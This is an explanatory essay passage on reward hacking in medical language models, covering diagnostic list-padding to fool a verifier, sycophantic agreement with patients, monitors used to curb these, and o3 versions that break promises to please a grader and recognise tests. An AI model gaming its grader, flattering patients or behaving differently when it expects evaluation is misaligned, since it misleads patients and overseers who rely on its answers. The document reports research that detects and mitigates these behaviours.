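In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacks that concern the medical content itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work like a pathologist. It read a patient's history and a description of the tissue, listed possible diagnoses and asked for further tests. A larger language model, the verifier, judged whether the list included the right diagnosis.

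During training, the model learned to add rare diseases to its list for every patient, since one might be right. It also gave diagnoses vague enough to cover many diseases, and the verifier tended to accept them. Some of its suggestions were impossible, such as a disease that does not occur in the patient's sex.

The reward depends on where the right diagnosis appears. If it is in position i on a list of n, the reward is

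e^(−i/τ) ÷ (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

where τ controls how quickly the reward falls down the list. The researchers used τ = 0.8 for the first list. With that setting, a right diagnosis at the top of a list of five earns 0.715. Adding a sixth disease lowers this to 0.714, so padding costs the model almost nothing.

A reward that checks only whether the right diagnosis is somewhere on the list does not penalize extra diagnoses. A version of the model trained on this reward listed an average of 9.6 diagnoses, close to the limit of ten in its instructions. The ranked reward, with a higher τ once test results were available, cut the average to 7.4 and raised the accuracy of the final diagnosis from 31.4% to 38.2%.

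Hua and colleagues targeted the hacks directly by prompting the verifier to check for contradictions with the case or with basic medical knowledge. They also gave it the diagnoses that the original doctors had considered and rejected, because a diagnosis that matches most of these is too vague to be useful. A detected hack counts as a miss and reduces the reward by a further 0.3, about 300 times the penalty for adding a sixth disease.

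The rejected diagnoses were available for only 384 of the 959 training cases, so the test for vagueness could not cover the other 575. The ablation experiments compare different forms of the diagnostic reward but do not compare training with and without the hacking penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty helped.

Training took about 40 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, four of which ran the verifier. A smaller verifier nearly halved the computation needed for judging but made serious mistakes.

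### Agreement with the patient

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat environment with a known fault in the reward. Each patient's question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was right half the time. The model earned 1 point if it agreed with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. The half point simulates a grader that favours agreeable answers.

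A model that always agrees with the patient earns an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. One that ignores the suggestion earns roughly its own accuracy, so agreeing earns more unless that accuracy reaches about 75%. Always answering correctly would earn the full point, but a weak model can't do that, whereas it can easily agree. The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which became more sycophantic during training.

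The researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could measure the hack exactly. A developer whose reward had an accidental fault would not know this, so the researchers also tested two kinds of monitor without this information. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a larger language model that read the responses. In its first version, each monitor triggered a penalty when it flagged a response.

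The first probe did not reduce sycophancy, and the first language-model judge reduced it somewhat. The researchers then made both monitors flag more responses and added easier questions to the training data. They also replaced the judge with a more capable model and discarded the responses that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. With these changes, sycophancy was 22.4 points lower with the probe and 23.2 points lower with the judge than without a monitor, about the same level as when they removed the fault from the reward.

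The improved probe lowered agreement with the physicians by 1.2 points, and the judge did not affect that agreement. However, a more capable judge costs more to run, and a monitor that flags more responses will also flag more good ones. The researchers knew what they were trying to prevent, as did the team that tied a scanner's field strength to breast cancer.

### What carries over from medical imaging

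Each method for finding hidden subgroups has a counterpart for language models.

| Medical imaging | Language models |
|---|---|
| Subgroup audit | The same question with and without a cue |
| Schema completion | A grading rubric that covers more than the final answer |
| A network trained to detect a suspected cue | A model given only part of the question |
| Error audit by a clinician | Expert reading of wrong answers and the reasoning behind them |

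Subgroup audits work better for medical language models than for imaging models. An auditor can easily add a sentence to a prompt or remove one without changing the rest of the case, whereas a chest drain is hard to edit out of an X-ray.

Pairing also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose an auditor asks each of 200 questions twice, with and without a patient's wrong suggestion, and the model's accuracy is about 70%. The suggestion turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls by 7.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about ±4.8 points. With two separate sets of 200 questions, the interval would be about ±9 points, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

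An auditor can still test only for cues they have thought of. Testing whether a patient's leading question affects a model won't show whether the length of the answer options does too. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue show whether a model relies on it only if the auditor compares the model's answers. Wang and colleagues removed arrows and other markings from 200 images and found that some models often mentioned the markings but lost little accuracy without them.

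A rubric can give credit for naming the right finding, asking for a missing image or correcting a patient's mistake. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's penalties are a short rubric of this kind, used during training. Like a list of subgroups, a rubric covers only what its writers included. The penalties would not apply to a vague diagnosis in the correct format, and Hua and colleagues' verifier did not check for agreement with a patient.

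Training a model on part of the input needs less foresight, because researchers don't have to name the cue in advance. The text-only Qwen model showed that answers to the X-ray questions could be predicted from the text, but not which cues made this possible. In the MedQA-MM study, a model given the answer options, some facts derived from them and the name of the dataset scored 57.8% on one benchmark, compared with 20% for guessing. This method shows what information a model could use, but not whether a leading model with access to the image relied on it.

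Language models can write out their reasoning, which gives expert reviewers a new source of evidence. However, Gu and colleagues read such explanations and found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image. A plausible explanation may also encourage automation bias in the clinician reading it. Written reasoning is most useful when it reveals a fault, such as a stated intention to choose an answer that will please a grader, and a sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

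### When behaviour depends on the grader

A chest drain detector gives the same output for the same X-ray regardless of who, if anyone, is checking it. A language model, however, may have learned something about how developers test and reward models, and that knowledge can affect its answers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) begin *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* with the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, an example of a model that produces right outputs for wrong reasons. They then consider a model that has learned to predict what its grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. These versions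 had no safety training, and newer models have since superseded o3.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
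|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in favour of the grader grew from 16 to 78 points between the two stages. A model that followed the company's leaders would show the opposite pattern.

To check whether the later version had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers also invented preferences about harmless matters of coding style and compared several pairs of authorities across 14 evaluations. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the pair. A general increase in suggestibility is therefore a less likely explanation, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

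These results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a dependence that a medical classifier cannot have. They come from coding and honesty tests and a single training run, so they are not evidence that any medical model behaves this way.

That dependence weakens some of the methods that carried over. Researchers can break the correlation between chest drains and collapsed lungs by adding training images of patients who have one without the other. More varied training questions may not separate pleasing the grader from helping the patient, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments earns full reward on all of them. Penalising a bad answer may also teach the model only what the grader checks in that situation.

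When paired prompts openly stated what the grader rewarded, Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised the prompts as tests and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators would prefer. This is one reason the researchers used training documents to change the models' beliefs. That method requires permission to fine-tune the model, which a hospital buying access to a commercial system may not have. The hospital could get good results for every group in a careful subgroup audit and still not know whether the model would give patients the same answers when it did not expect to be graded.
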